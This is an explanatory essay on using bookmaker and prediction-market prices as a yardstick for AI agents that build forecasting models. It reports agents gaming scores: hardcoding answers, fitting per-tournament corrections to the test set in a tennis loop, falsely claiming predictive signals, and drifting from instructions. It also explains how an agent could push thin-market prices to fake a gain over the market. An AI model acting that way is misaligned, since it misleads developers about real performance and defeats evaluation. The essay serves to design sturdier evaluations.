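# Market prices as an outside yardstick for AI agents that build forecasting models

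## The proposal and how odds become probabilities

A forecasting model is a computer program that uses past data to give a probability to each possible outcome of a future event. For a football match, it might give a 46% chance of a home win, 28% of a draw and 26% of an away win. People build these models by repeatedly making a change, testing the new version on events whose results they already know, and keeping the change if the test score improves. AI coding agents can now run this loop unattended for hours. A forecasting-research agent is an AI agent that writes, trains and revises a forecasting model this way. Its scorer is the code and data that turn the model's forecasts into the test score.

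The loop keeps any edit that improves the score, whatever the reason. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran such a loop on a task outside forecasting. The agents had to write a program that uses an error-filled automatic transcript to identify which Quran verses someone recited. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts, starting from a blank file. The scorer was read-only, and lower scores were better. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. Much of that difference came from answers that Codex had written directly into its programs, between 19 and 41 verse numbers per attempt.

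The researchers repeated the experiment with some recordings held back for a final test. They told the agents about the hidden test, stopped showing them the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers and the difference in score both disappeared. On the hidden recordings, Codex made fewer errors than Claude Code in finding and splitting the verses. An agent's work can therefore include both real improvement and gaming, and its score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

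Other work has found similar behavior. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard programming tasks the leading agents tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. In *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 systems-programming tasks, every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but hidden tests that combined the same features revealed programs that did not work properly. In *How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation*, Oak (2026) describes an agent that raised a tennis model's score without improving its forecasts.

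One proposed remedy is to compare the model's forecasts with market prices, which come from outside the developer's computer. Bets on events such as football matches and elections help to set these public prices, which anyone can turn into probabilities. The developer records the model's forecast and the market's price for the same event, waits for the result, and scores both. The main measure is the gain over the market, which is the market's error minus the model's error on the same events, so a positive gain means the model did better.

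*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies a very plain version of this to AI agents that submit forecasts directly. The questions come from Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of real events, but the agents do not trade. Each agent submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts before a deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards, so it cannot revise them in between. The market's price at the deadline is the baseline, and the results come from a public record outside the organisers' control. An agent that copies the price gets a gain of exactly zero. The same arithmetic would work for an agent that builds a model to do the forecasting.

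### Odds, contracts and the closing line

Decimal odds are the total payout on a winning bet of one unit, including the stake. At odds of 2.10, a winning $10 bet returns $21, for a profit of $11. Bets at these odds break even in the long run if they win 1/2.10, or 47.6%, of the time, so the inverse of the odds is a rough first estimate of the probability.

A bookmaker quotes odds and takes the other side of every bet. A betting exchange instead matches customers who back an outcome with customers who bet against it, and usually charges a commission on winnings. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that commonly pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract trades at 62 cents, buying it is profitable on average only if the event's chance exceeds 62%, and selling it only if the chance is lower. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*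 (2026) therefore treats such a price as the participants' collective prediction. Buyers usually offer a little less than sellers ask, so researchers often use the midpoint.

These prices move because people who think one is wrong can make money by betting against it. Suppose a team's best striker gets hurt in training. The first people to hear of it bet on the opponents at the old odds. As their money arrives, the bookmaker cuts the odds on the opponents and lengthens them on the injured player's team, even if nobody has announced the injury.

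Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, describe how "soft" bookmakers, which have high margins and large advertising budgets, restrict or shut out customers who keep winning. "Sharp" bookmakers such as Pinnacle operate on low margins and high volume. They accept informed bettors, use those customers' bets to adjust their odds, and sell forecasts to the soft bookmakers.

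The closing line is the last price quoted before an event starts or a market shuts. By then the line-ups and weather are known and the best-informed bettors have had time to bet, so the closing line should reflect more information than any earlier price. Many prediction markets, however, stay open while the event unfolds, so their last price can reflect a nearly settled result rather than a forecast. For example, a contract may trade at 99 cents when almost all the votes have been counted. Foresight Arena avoids this problem by setting its own deadline.

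### From odds to probabilities

A match might have closing odds of 2.10 for a home win, 3.50 for a draw and 3.80 for an away win. The inverses of these odds are 0.476, 0.286 and 0.263, which add up to 1.025. True probabilities would add up to 1. The extra 0.025 is the bookmaker's margin, or overround, from which the bookmaker expects to profit.

The commonest way to remove the margin is to divide each inverse by their sum:

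pᵢ = (1/oᵢ) / (1/o₁ + 1/o₂ + 1/o₃)

Here oᵢ is the decimal odds on outcome i and pᵢ is its implied probability. This method, called proportional normalisation, gives probabilities of 46.5% for a home win, 27.9% for a draw and 25.7% for an away win, which add up to 100.1% because of rounding.

Hegarty and Whelan derive the formula by assuming that a $1 bet has the same expected payout, µ, whichever outcome it backs. Each probability times its odds then equals µ. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, µ must equal one divided by the sum of the inverse odds, and the formula above is the only solution. In the example µ is about 0.976, so a bettor loses an average of 2.4 cents per dollar on any of the three outcomes. Assuming equal expected payouts is a strong form of market efficiency. A weaker form requires only that no bet has a positive expected return, so a bettor could lose an average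 of one cent per dollar on favourites and fifteen on outsiders.

In real odds, bets on unlikely outcomes tend to lose more on average than bets on likely ones, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) therefore call the equal-loss assumption naive and propose a replacement in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, uses an older formula by the economist Hyun Song Shin, which assumes that a small share of bettors have inside information. For the example match, Shin's formula gives 46.7%, 27.8% and 25.5%. The choice of formula changes each probability by at most about 0.2 percentage points here, but if a model seems to beat the market by a very small margin, that choice may account for its lead.

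When odds come from many bookmakers, their probabilities also have to be combined. For *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) gathered odds from 15 to 25 bookmakers for each of the 104 matches at the 2026 football World Cup, using the last available snapshot before kickoff. They normalised each bookmaker's odds separately, took the median probability for each outcome, and rescaled the three medians to add up to 1.

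### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. For a match with three possible results, Schröder and colleagues add the three squared differences and then average over matches. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a forecast of one third for each result scores 2/3. For a yes-or-no question, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov square only the error on "yes", so their scores run from 0 to 1 and are not comparable with those of Schröder and colleagues.

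Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, averaged over all forecasts. The probabilities given to other outcomes don't affect it, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs has an infinite log loss.

Suppose a model gives the example match probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20%, so its probability of a home win is higher than the market's 46.5%. If the home side wins, the market's Brier score is (0.465 − 1)² + 0.279² + 0.257² = 0.430, and its log loss is −ln(0.465) = 0.767. The table shows the same calculations for every result.

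| Result | Market Brier | Model Brier | Market log loss | Model log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.430 | 0.305 | 0.767 | 0.598 |
| Draw | 0.802 | 0.905 | 1.278 | 1.386 |
| Away win | 0.846 | 1.005 | 1.360 | 1.609 |

A single match gives almost no evidence about whether the model or the market forecasts better. The model's gain over the market in Brier score is 0.125 if the home team wins and −0.159 if the away team wins. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, its average gain over many such matches would be only 0.011.

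Both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. For the yes-or-no Brier score, if an event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 60% but reports 80% expects a score of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.24 they would expect from reporting 60%.

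Pitcan scored forecasts for 2,660 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league, with lower scores being better. Giving a home win, a draw and an away win equal probabilities scored 0.667, and using their past frequencies scored 0.657. A well-known statistical model that rates each team's attack and defence scored 0.586, and the market scored 0.572. The model therefore achieved about 85% of the market's improvement over equal probabilities, so any gains over the market, if they exist at all, are likely to be small.

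### The argument in four premises

The case for market prices as a yardstick for forecasting-research agents rests on four claims.

1. The agent cannot alter the price, the result or the comparison.
2. The price is close to the best probability available.
3. A model does better against the price only by forecasting better.
4. Enough such prices exist, soon enough, on the questions of interest.

If all four hold, a developer can leave an agent alone overnight and trust a positive gain in the morning. Each can fail independently, and each failure causes a different problem.

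An outside price protects the comparison only if the agent cannot edit the scoring program or the files it reads. An agent in a sandbox cannot change the odds or the result of Saturday's game. But a program still has to match forecasts to events, remove the margin from the odds and calculate the difference, and it usually runs on the developer's own machine.

The market's Brier score gives a zero point for judging a model. It does not help the agent decide which of two edits is better, because subtracting it from the scores of two versions tested on the same 500 matches leaves their order unchanged. The market's accuracy matters because it helps the developer spot suspiciously good results. If closing odds are about as good as public forecasts get, a model that beats them comfortably over hundreds of matches has either found something that professional bettors missed or used information about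 the results it was meant to predict, so the developer knows to look. Beating a weak reference point gives no such warning. Pitcan corrects his own earlier study for using one. That study reported 53.0% of results called correctly and compared that with 33% for blind guessing, although always picking the home side would be right in 44.1% of matches over nineteen seasons.

The claim that only better forecasting improves the comparison can fail in the most ways. A model can also improve its result through luck, as the single match shows, or by using the market's own forecast. Pitcan describes a common design in which researchers feed bookmakers' odds into a model and then compare the model's accuracy with the bookmakers'. The model then gets credit for coming close to a forecast it was given. If it is slightly less accurate than the bookmakers, it has probably discarded information. Bettors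 have their own measure against the price, closing line value, which compares the odds someone took with the closing odds on the same bet and needs the same scrutiny.

The big football leagues produce dozens of matches a week, bookmakers price all of them, and each one ends within a couple of hours. Few other subjects offer so many priced events with such quick results. Schröder and colleagues keep their comparison with closing odds in an appendix because, they write, such odds "do not transfer directly to other domains". For example, there may be no market price for the results of a ten-year drug study, and the developer of an agent that forecasts them would have to wait ten years to score the forecast.

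### Three uses of a price

The proposal is mainly to use market prices as a reference score. The model's forecast and the market's are both scored against the actual result. Researchers also train models on prices and have agents bet at them, but evidence about one of these uses does not directly apply to the others.

A price can be a training target. *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis* (2025) presents a model built to predict the bookmakers' odds themselves, which it treats as a "gold-standard benchmark". The model learns more from each match this way, because a result is only a win or a loss, while the odds indicate whether the win was expected. However, a model trained to imitate the market also learns the market's mistakes, and a perfect imitation has a gain of zero.

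Agents can also bet at market prices. In *KellyBench*, by Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), AI agents build models of English Premier League football, stake a simulated bankroll at closing odds and are rewarded for its growth. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) similarly replays recorded prediction-market data for trading agents. An agent with good probabilities can still go broke by betting too much, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to profit as a measure of forecasting because it also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk.

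Still, profit and forecasting error have a tight mathematical link. Grady and colleagues give the expected growth of a bettor's log-wealth when the odds contain no margin and the bettor spreads the whole bankroll over the outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities:

growth = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p)

Here p* stands for the true probabilities, q for the market's and p for the bettor's. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a forecast is from the truth. The bettor's wealth grows only if its forecast is closer to the truth than the market's. The right-hand side equals the market's expected log loss minus the bettor's.

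When the inverse odds sum to 1.025, the margin reduces the log-wealth of a bettor who spreads the bankroll this way by about 0.025 per match. In Pitcan's Serie A test, the team-rating model trailed the market by 0.024 in log loss. Even a model that beat the market by that amount, which would be a real forecasting edge, would lose this bettor a little money. A more selective bettor could do better by betting only where the odds look generous. The KellyBench agents can do this, but they face a margin of around 5.3%.

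## What the agent can still change when the price is fixed

The first premise was that the agent cannot alter the price, the result or the comparison. The comparison is the most vulnerable of the three, because the agent may be able to edit the files it depends on and can repeat it many times. Both problems occurred in the tennis experiment that Oak described in March 2026, though this is one developer's account of one run.

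### The tennis loop

Oak, a software developer, wanted to predict the winners of professional tennis matches. An agent built the first version of the model in about three hours. The model gave every player a chess-style rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss, and kept a separate rating for each playing surface. It used about 230 numbers per match, including these ratings, recent form and past meetings between the players. XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, turned those numbers into a probability.

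The model learned from 132,503 men's matches and 112,343 women's matches from seasons up to 2025. Oak tested it on 607 men's and 335 women's matches from the start of 2026.

The score was the ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks matches by the first-listed player's chance of winning. It is the probability that the model gave the first-listed player a better chance in a randomly chosen match that the first-listed player won than in one that the first-listed player lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Oak averaged the men's and women's scores, and the first model's average was 0.7454.

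A script then launched up to 50 Codex agents one after another. Each agent read Oak's instructions and a log of earlier attempts, edited one or more of four files, and ran the test. The script kept the edit if the score beat the best so far, and otherwise restored the previous version. The rules barred the agents from changing the data, the tests or the script itself.

The first eleven rounds raised the score to 0.7609, and the edits made sense for tennis. The largest gain, 0.0055, came from giving the men's and women's tours separate model settings. Agents also added inputs such as the round of the tournament and each player's form that season, and built small extra models, or specialists, for particular conditions such as clay courts.

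The score improved little in rounds 12 to 15. From round 16 the agents added narrower specialists, including one for round-of-16 matches on clay. Each looked reasonable on its own, but the gains were about as small as before. In round 22 an agent added specialists for single tournaments, such as Delray Beach and Rio de Janeiro, and the score jumped by 0.0091. Oak estimates that the test had perhaps five Delray Beach matches. The specialist completely replaced the main model for those matches. Two rounds later the model had 22 specialists.

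The biggest jump came in round 30, when the score rose by 0.0212, more than in the first eleven rounds combined. The agents were now adding fixed corrections to the model's forecasts for particular tournaments and rounds. The code converted each probability into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), added a number, and converted the result back. The number was 3.75 for Dubai quarter-finals, which turns a 50% chance into 98%, and −1 for Acapulco, which turns 50% into 27%. Because the corrections differed between tournaments, they could change the order of the 942 matches and so the ROC-AUC, which a single correction for all matches would have left almost unchanged. By round 33 there were 122 corrections and the score was 0.8523.

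Oak reverted these edits and changed the loop. The function that calculated the score had been in one of the four editable files, so he moved it to a separate file, and the script now rejects any run that modifies it. The script also rejects a model if any forecast is outside 1% to 99%, if the average forecast is outside 35% to 65%, or if the forecasts hardly vary. After these changes the score was 0.7449, slightly below its starting value. About 200 more agent runs raised it to 0.7611, where it stayed.

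Oak's code suggests that locking the scoring file would not have stopped the agents from cheating. He thinks they had rewritten the scorer and that the lock "solved the whole class of problem", but the 122 corrections were in the function that produces the model's forecasts. A locked scorer would have received the corrected forecasts and given them the same high score. The limits on the forecasts would have stopped only the crudest corrections, since adding 2 to the log-odds turns 50% into 88%, well inside the permitted range. Oak concedes that a clever agent could still cheat within those limits, and also recommends a separate holdout.

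He also calls the gains from the first eleven rounds honest. Those edits were more sensible than the later ones, but the script chose them by their effect on the same 942 matches, so some of that gain may be luck too.

### Would closing odds have stopped it?

Even if Oak had put the closing odds for all 942 matches in a read-only file and told the agents to maximise the gain over the market, the loop would have gone wrong in the same way. If the market gave a player 60% and the player won, the market's Brier score for that match was 0.16. A correction of 3.75 turns 60% into 98.5%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.0002. The model then appears to beat the bookmaker by 0.16 on that match, even though the agent hasn't changed the odds. A correction fitted to the results of past matches will beat any forecast made before those matches began.

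The odds would also have shown Oak that 0.8523 was too good, because bookmakers' prices are a good guide to how predictable tennis is. For *Intransitive Player Dominance and Market Inefficiency in Tennis Forecasting*, Clegg and Cartlidge (2025) collected Pinnacle's odds for 8,375 men's and women's matches between January 2023 and June 2025. The favourite won 69.0% of the time, and the odds had a Brier score of 0.196. The best of four statistical models, a version of the chess rating that accounts for how many games each player won, picked the winner 66.4% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.212. The odds came from the Tennis-Data archive, whose prices are closing odds according to *A new model for predicting the winner in tennis* (Arcagni, Candila and Grassi, 2022).

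To compare this Brier score with Oak's score, we have to convert it to a ROC-AUC. We can do this roughly if the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that players with a 70% forecast win about 70% of the time. If the forecasts also follow a symmetric beta distribution, a Brier score of 0.196 corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.77. Published models fit this conversion. Poudel, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of model on men's tennis in *A Unified Benchmark of Machine Learning and Deep Neural Networks*, and the best of each kind had a ROC-AUC between 0.7245 and 0.7305 and a Brier score between 0.207 and 0.212. Oak's starting score of 0.7454 and his later 0.7611 are both between these models and the bookmakers, which is plausible for a good model built from free data.

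A ROC-AUC of 0.8523 is not believable. A well-calibrated model with that score would pick the winner in roughly 77% of matches, eight percentage points more often than Pinnacle's odds do. On a test of this size, chance could easily move a ROC-AUC by about 0.02, but it is very unlikely to move it by 0.08.

The ceiling depends on which matches are in the test. *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis* reports that bookmakers' favourites won 74.1% of 1,684 matches at seven Grand Slam tournaments in 2024 and 2025. These tournaments match top players with much weaker ones, and the men play best of five sets, which gives the stronger player more time to recover from a bad start. Oak got the idea for his project from a student's model with a reported accuracy of 85.3% at the 2025 Australian Open. That is about eleven percentage points above the bookmakers' figure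 for the seven tournaments, so it would have been worth comparing the model with the odds before the loop began.

The same paper compares seven published models with the bookmakers on each model's own set of matches. Only one model picked more winners than the bookmakers, by 0.1 percentage points, and it used their odds as an input.

However, a check against the market price would have raised the alarm late. Just before round 30, the score was 0.7910, which exceeded the estimate for closing odds by no more than luck could explain. By then the agents had been adding single-tournament specialists for eight rounds. Oak suggests a simpler alarm that pauses the loop whenever a gain is more than three times the recent average. This would have gone off at round 22, when the usual gain was around 0.0015 and the new one was 0.0091. It would have missed the narrow specialists of rounds 16 to 21, whose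 gains looked normal.

### The best of 200 worthless models

The agents could fit their models to the test without opening the results file. Each test score gave the agent a little information about who had won, and the script kept whichever edits suited those matches. This improves the test score even when every edit is worthless, and the size of the improvement can be calculated.

Suppose that in each of 942 matches both players are equally likely to win, and the market correctly gives each a 50% chance. An agent produces a worthless model by tossing a coin for every match and moving the market's probability up or down by five percentage points. When the move is in the right direction, the model's Brier score is 0.45² = 0.2025, which is 0.0475 better than the market's 0.25. When the move is in the wrong direction, the score is 0.55² = 0.3025, which is 0.0525 worse. Each happens half the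 time, so the model does worse than the market by an average of 0.0025 per match.

Over 942 matches, luck moves this average by about 0.0016 either way (one standard deviation). A single worthless model will therefore seem to beat the market about 6% of the time. If the agent makes 200 of them independently, about twelve will seem to beat it, and the best will typically be 2.75 standard deviations above the average:

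−0.0025 + 2.75 × 0.0016 ≈ +0.002

The winning model has moved in the right direction in about 513 matches, compared with 471 expected by chance. On the next 942 matches, it will go back to losing 0.0025. The table gives the best model's typical apparent gain for different numbers of attempts.

| Worthless models tried | Best apparent gain, 942 matches | Best apparent gain, 9,420 matches |
|---|---|---|
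| 1 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.0000 | −0.0017 |
| 50 | +0.0012 | −0.0013 |
| 200 | +0.0020 | −0.0011 |
| 1,000 | +0.0028 | −0.0008 |

A test ten times as large solves the problem for these particular models but not in general, because with more matches the agent can gain from smaller moves. With moves of 1.4 points instead of five, the best of 200 worthless models would still show a false gain on 9,420 matches, though a much smaller one of about 0.0002.

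Real loops can produce a larger false gain than this, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. Suppose the agent keeps all 200 worthless models, reverses those that were right in half the matches or fewer, and takes a majority vote of the 200 on each match. The vote will be right in about 64% of the 942 matches. Moving the market's probability five points toward the vote's pick gives an apparent gain of about 0.012, six times that of the best single model. The agent needs only the 200 scores to do this, even though it cannot edit the scorer or change the prices. It has learned nothing about tennis, and it will still lose 0.0025 per match on new matches.

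### When the agent decides whether it has won

An agent with no access to the final test can still mislead a developer by reporting that its model works when it does not. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens. The benchmark was a historical average instead of a market price, but the agents faced the same kind of decision.

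Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might help to predict them. It had up to 40 calls to run code or try out models, then had to say whether its forecasts would beat the historical average return. A separate program tested the submitted model on the next 360 months, which the agent never saw. In 110 of the simulated datasets, none of the eight series was related to future returns, so the right answer was always that the forecasts would not beat the average.

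GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly answered yes in 16% of these datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34%, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in 35% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. For comparison, Liu ran a standard statistical test on each of the eight series and on the recent average return, correcting for the nine tests. The test gave a false alarm in 8% of the same datasets. The target was 5%, but these datasets happened to contain unusually many series that looked useful by chance.

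The agents' readiness to report a signal did help them find real ones. In 80 other datasets, one series explained 1% of the variation in returns, a weak signal but one useful to an investor. Terra found it in 84% of cases, Opus in 74%, Sol in 57% and Qwen in 44%, against 56% for the statistical test. Most of the advantage seems to come from a lower standard of evidence. When Liu loosened the statistical test until it gave as many false alarms as each agent, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better than the test, and Qwen was much worse.

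Liu then added a sentence to the instructions telling the agents to say yes only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account everything they had tried. This almost eliminated false alarms, but it also eliminated many correct findings. For this comparison, Liu reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, so their starting figures differ slightly from those above.

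| Agent | False alarms, before → after | Real signals found, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

Sol and Terra became far stricter than the instruction asked. A statistical test with a false-alarm rate of only 1% would have found about 25% of the signals. The agents were also sensitive to hints. In a related experiment, Terra said yes in 87% of datasets when told that earlier research pointed to a real signal, but in only 34% of the same datasets when told that prediction was very unlikely to work. A developer who writes optimistic instructions may therefore make the agent's conclusions more optimistic.

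Liu suggests that the agent submit its forecasts and someone else evaluate them on data the agent has not seen, using a rule chosen in advance. When Liu tried this, false alarms stayed at or below 5%, but the rule found only 25% to 28% of the real signals in the commercial agents' forecasts. A model is likely to have at most a small advantage over the market, and a fair test will usually miss an advantage that small unless there is a great deal of data.

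### A locked scorer and a later test

Liu's agents each gave a single verdict, while Oak's loop kept editing one model. Minchul Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, ran a loop like Oak's with a scorer that the agent was not allowed to edit, and added a test on later data. (This Shin is not the economist behind the formula for removing a bookmaker's margin.)

The task was to combine the forecasts of 23 professional forecasters into a single forecast of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat. The agent, Claude Code, could edit one file. A fixed program gave the file's code only past data at each date, calculated its typical error (the root mean squared error) over 65 quarters from 2000 to 2016, and kept the edits that reduced the error. Shin ran three separate searches, with 661 attempts in total, all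 of them logged. He assembled data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, so no agent could have tuned its method to a score on those quarters.

The table shows each method's error as a share of the simple average's error, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Search | Attempts | 2000–2016, used in the search | 2017–2025, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
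| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three methods beat the simple average during the search. On new data, two still beat it, by smaller margins, and one did worse than the average. The search scores did not predict this failure, since the method that failed had scored better than one of the other two. The last large step in the third search was to blend in forecasts from a second method, which reduced the error on the old data from 0.869 to 0.808 of the simple average's but increased it on the new data from 1.020 to 1.089.

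With only 36 quarters of data, including the collapse of spring 2020, none of the differences from the simple average is statistically significant. When Shin rebuilt the data from the original sources and repeated the exercise, the results for the first two methods held up, but the third came out slightly better than the average instead of worse. The experiment still shows how much an improvement can shrink outside the search. The second method seemed to cut the error almost in half, but on new data the reduction was a fifth.

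Shin's log also shows that written instructions had little effect. He had asked for a better way to tune one method and wrote "Do not try to combine with other methods", but the same instructions encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. All three searches drifted from the original task, and the most successful one ended up with a different method altogether. The program enforced the rule about past data by controlling what the agent's code received, but the scorer measured only error, so nothing enforced the rule about methods.

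A test on later quarters works only once. If the developer looks at the result, has the agent improve the model and tests it on the same quarters again, those quarters become part of the search, as Shin points out, and the arithmetic of the 200 worthless models applies to them too.

### Scoring only what happens after the forecast

One way to keep testing an agent is to use new events each time. In *Propose, Don't Judge*, Qu, Chen and Wang (2026) built such a system for agents that look for patterns in share prices. The agent can propose any number of trading rules. A separate program, which the agent cannot change, scores each rule only on the days after the agent submitted it.

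The program tests each rule by placing imaginary bets, starting with a capital of 1. Every day it bets part of that capital that the rule works, setting the stake before the day's prices are known. If the rule is worthless, the capital is not expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check every day and stop at any time without invalidating the test. Testing many rules requires a higher threshold. The simplest correction for 200 candidates multiplies it by 200, from 20 to 4,000. Qu and colleagues use a less severe correction, which also counts every rule the agent has ever submitted.

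Qu and colleagues compared this program with three laxer judges that imitated common practice, using ten years of data on 500 Chinese shares. The strict program accepted an average of 11.7 rules per run that later failed to cover their trading costs. The laxer judges accepted between 86 and 196 such rules when a simple script proposed them, and between 37 and 78 when a language model did. Part of this difference arises because the counting method favours a judge that waits. If only the days after a rule was accepted are counted, the strict program made 5 to 11 times fewer mistakes with the script and 2.6 to 4.9 times fewer with the language model.

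The test took about 500 trading days, or two years, to accept a good rule, and the resulting investments earned less relative to their risk than a portfolio built without it.

The same method works with bookmakers' odds. The capital starts at 1, and each match multiplies it by the model's probability for the actual result divided by the market's. If the market's probabilities are exactly right, the expected multiplier is 1 whatever the model forecasts, so the capital again has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The logarithm of the capital is the model's total gain over the market in log loss. A model with a real gain of 0.01 per match, which would be impressive, needs about 300 matches to reach 20, since ln(20)/0.01 ≈ 300. If it is one of 200 candidates and has to reach 4,000, it needs about 830. The big football leagues play that many in a few months, while a long-term investor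 might wait years for prices to settle.

### What has to be out of the agent's reach

For a positive gain over the market to mean anything, a developer has to keep six things away from the agent.

1. The scorer, including the code that matches forecasts to prices and removes the margin. Suppose an edit, or an innocent bug, attaches each price to the wrong player. A player with a true 60% chance now appears in the market's column at 40%, and the market's expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.28. A model that simply repeats the correct price then seems to gain 0.04 per match.

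2. The file of prices. The copy on the developer's disk is an ordinary file, so the developer can keep a second one elsewhere and use it for the final comparison.

3. The results. Ideally the matches have not happened yet. If they have, the results belong on another computer, and the developer should release as few scores as possible, because every score gives away something about them. A language model may also remember past results from its training, which no file permission can prevent.

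4. The choice of events. A worthless model of the kind described above loses to the market over 942 matches, but if the matches come from 20 tournaments of equal size, it will seem to win at seven or eight of them. An agent that can decide afterwards which tournaments count will always have good news. The model that Clegg and Cartlidge built had a worse Brier score than Pinnacle's odds on every surface, for both men and women. It nevertheless made a simulated profit of 3.26% on 1,903 bets in matches between players whose past results formed loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They had a reason to expect bookmakers to misjudge such matches. The profit is good evidence only if the rule for choosing them came before the results.

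5. The time of the price. Friday's odds do not reflect an injury that the team announces on Saturday, so a model that reads Saturday's news can beat them without any skill. If several prices are on file for each match, the agent could also pick whichever makes the market look worst. One rule, such as the last price before the start, has to apply to every match.

6. The number of attempts. The developer needs a limit, a complete log and a final test that the agent cannot repeat. Counting the versions that reach the official scorer may not be enough. Oak noticed that some rounds of his loop ended with no changes at all and at first could not see why. The agents had tried several ideas, tested them privately, found that none raised the score, and deleted them.

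## Whether the price or the result itself can be moved

A developer can block access to the scorer and the file of prices, but the prices come from public trading, and the results come from whatever source the market has named. An agent that only reads prices cannot, in practice, change the prices or the results. An agent that can place orders, publish, or act on websites might be able to. Its power over a price depends mainly on the market's liquidity, meaning how much anyone can buy or sell without moving the price.

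Tests on recorded data avoid the problem. *PredictionMarketBench* uses recordings from Kalshi, a prediction market regulated in the United States, so the agent's trades cannot change later prices. For the same reason, the simulated profits leave out how other traders would have responded.

### How an order moves a price

An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that are waiting on an exchange. Suppose buyers are offering 60 cents each for up to 500 contracts on an event, and sellers are offering 100 contracts at 62 cents, 100 at 64 cents and 300 at 70 cents. The midpoint between the highest buy offer and the lowest sell offer is 61 cents.

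An agent now buys 200 contracts, 100 at 62 cents and 100 at 64 cents, for a total of $126. The cheapest remaining offer is 70 cents, so the midpoint rises to 65 cents. The purchase has raised the apparent probability by four percentage points, even if the agent has no information about the event.

At the new midpoint, the 200 contracts are valued at $130, a profit of $4. But buyers would pay only 60 cents each, so the agent would lose $6 if it sold them. An agent scored on later prices could therefore learn to buy in thin markets shortly before each evaluation. Closing line value has the same weakness if the agent's own bets move the closing odds. Scoring trades on the final payout removes this incentive, because each contract pays $1 or nothing regardless of what the agent did to the price.

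Waiting for the result does not protect the comparison with the market, though. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and its contract trades at 60 cents. Just before the organisers record the price, an agent sells enough contracts to push it down to 50 cents. The market's expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.25, so a model that forecasts 60% now has an expected gain of 0.01 over the market. The agent will probably lose money on the trades, but that doesn't matter if it is scored only on this gain. Foresight Arena, which takes Polymarket's price at a deadline as its baseline, could be manipulated this way if a participant also had money to trade.

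A developer can estimate how far an agent's orders would move a price using Kyle's lambda, the price change per unit of net buying. Calculating it requires knowing whether a buyer or a seller started each trade. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, compared Polymarket's public data feed with the blockchain, the permanent record of its trades. The direction inferred from the feed was right only about 59% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Switching from the feed to the blockchain reversed the sign of lambda in 60% of the markets compared in one week and 43% in another, so a developer who relied on the feed could conclude that buying pushes prices down.

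### Whether other traders undo the change

In the example, anyone who still thinks the event has a 61% chance can profit by selling to people who will now pay more. Hanson and Oprea argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that this opportunity can make a market with a manipulator more accurate on average than one without.

They adapt a model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, one trader knows what a contract is worth, other people trade for unrelated reasons, and a dealer sets the price after seeing only the total of everyone's orders. The unrelated orders hide the informed trader's. In the simplest version:

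expected profit of the informed trader = ½ × σᵥ × σᵤ

Here σᵥ measures uncertainty about the contract's value, and σᵤ measures the amount of trading unrelated to that value. If other traders cannot guess which way a manipulator wants to push the price, the manipulator's orders add to σᵤ. Doubling σᵤ doubles the profit from being informed, so more people find research worthwhile. If traders do expect a push in one direction, they allow for it, and on average it doesn't affect the price.

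Hanson argues in his Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* that manipulation changes how others trade, because the chance to profit from manipulators attracts informed traders. If everyone else carried on as before, a manipulator's purchase would raise the price.

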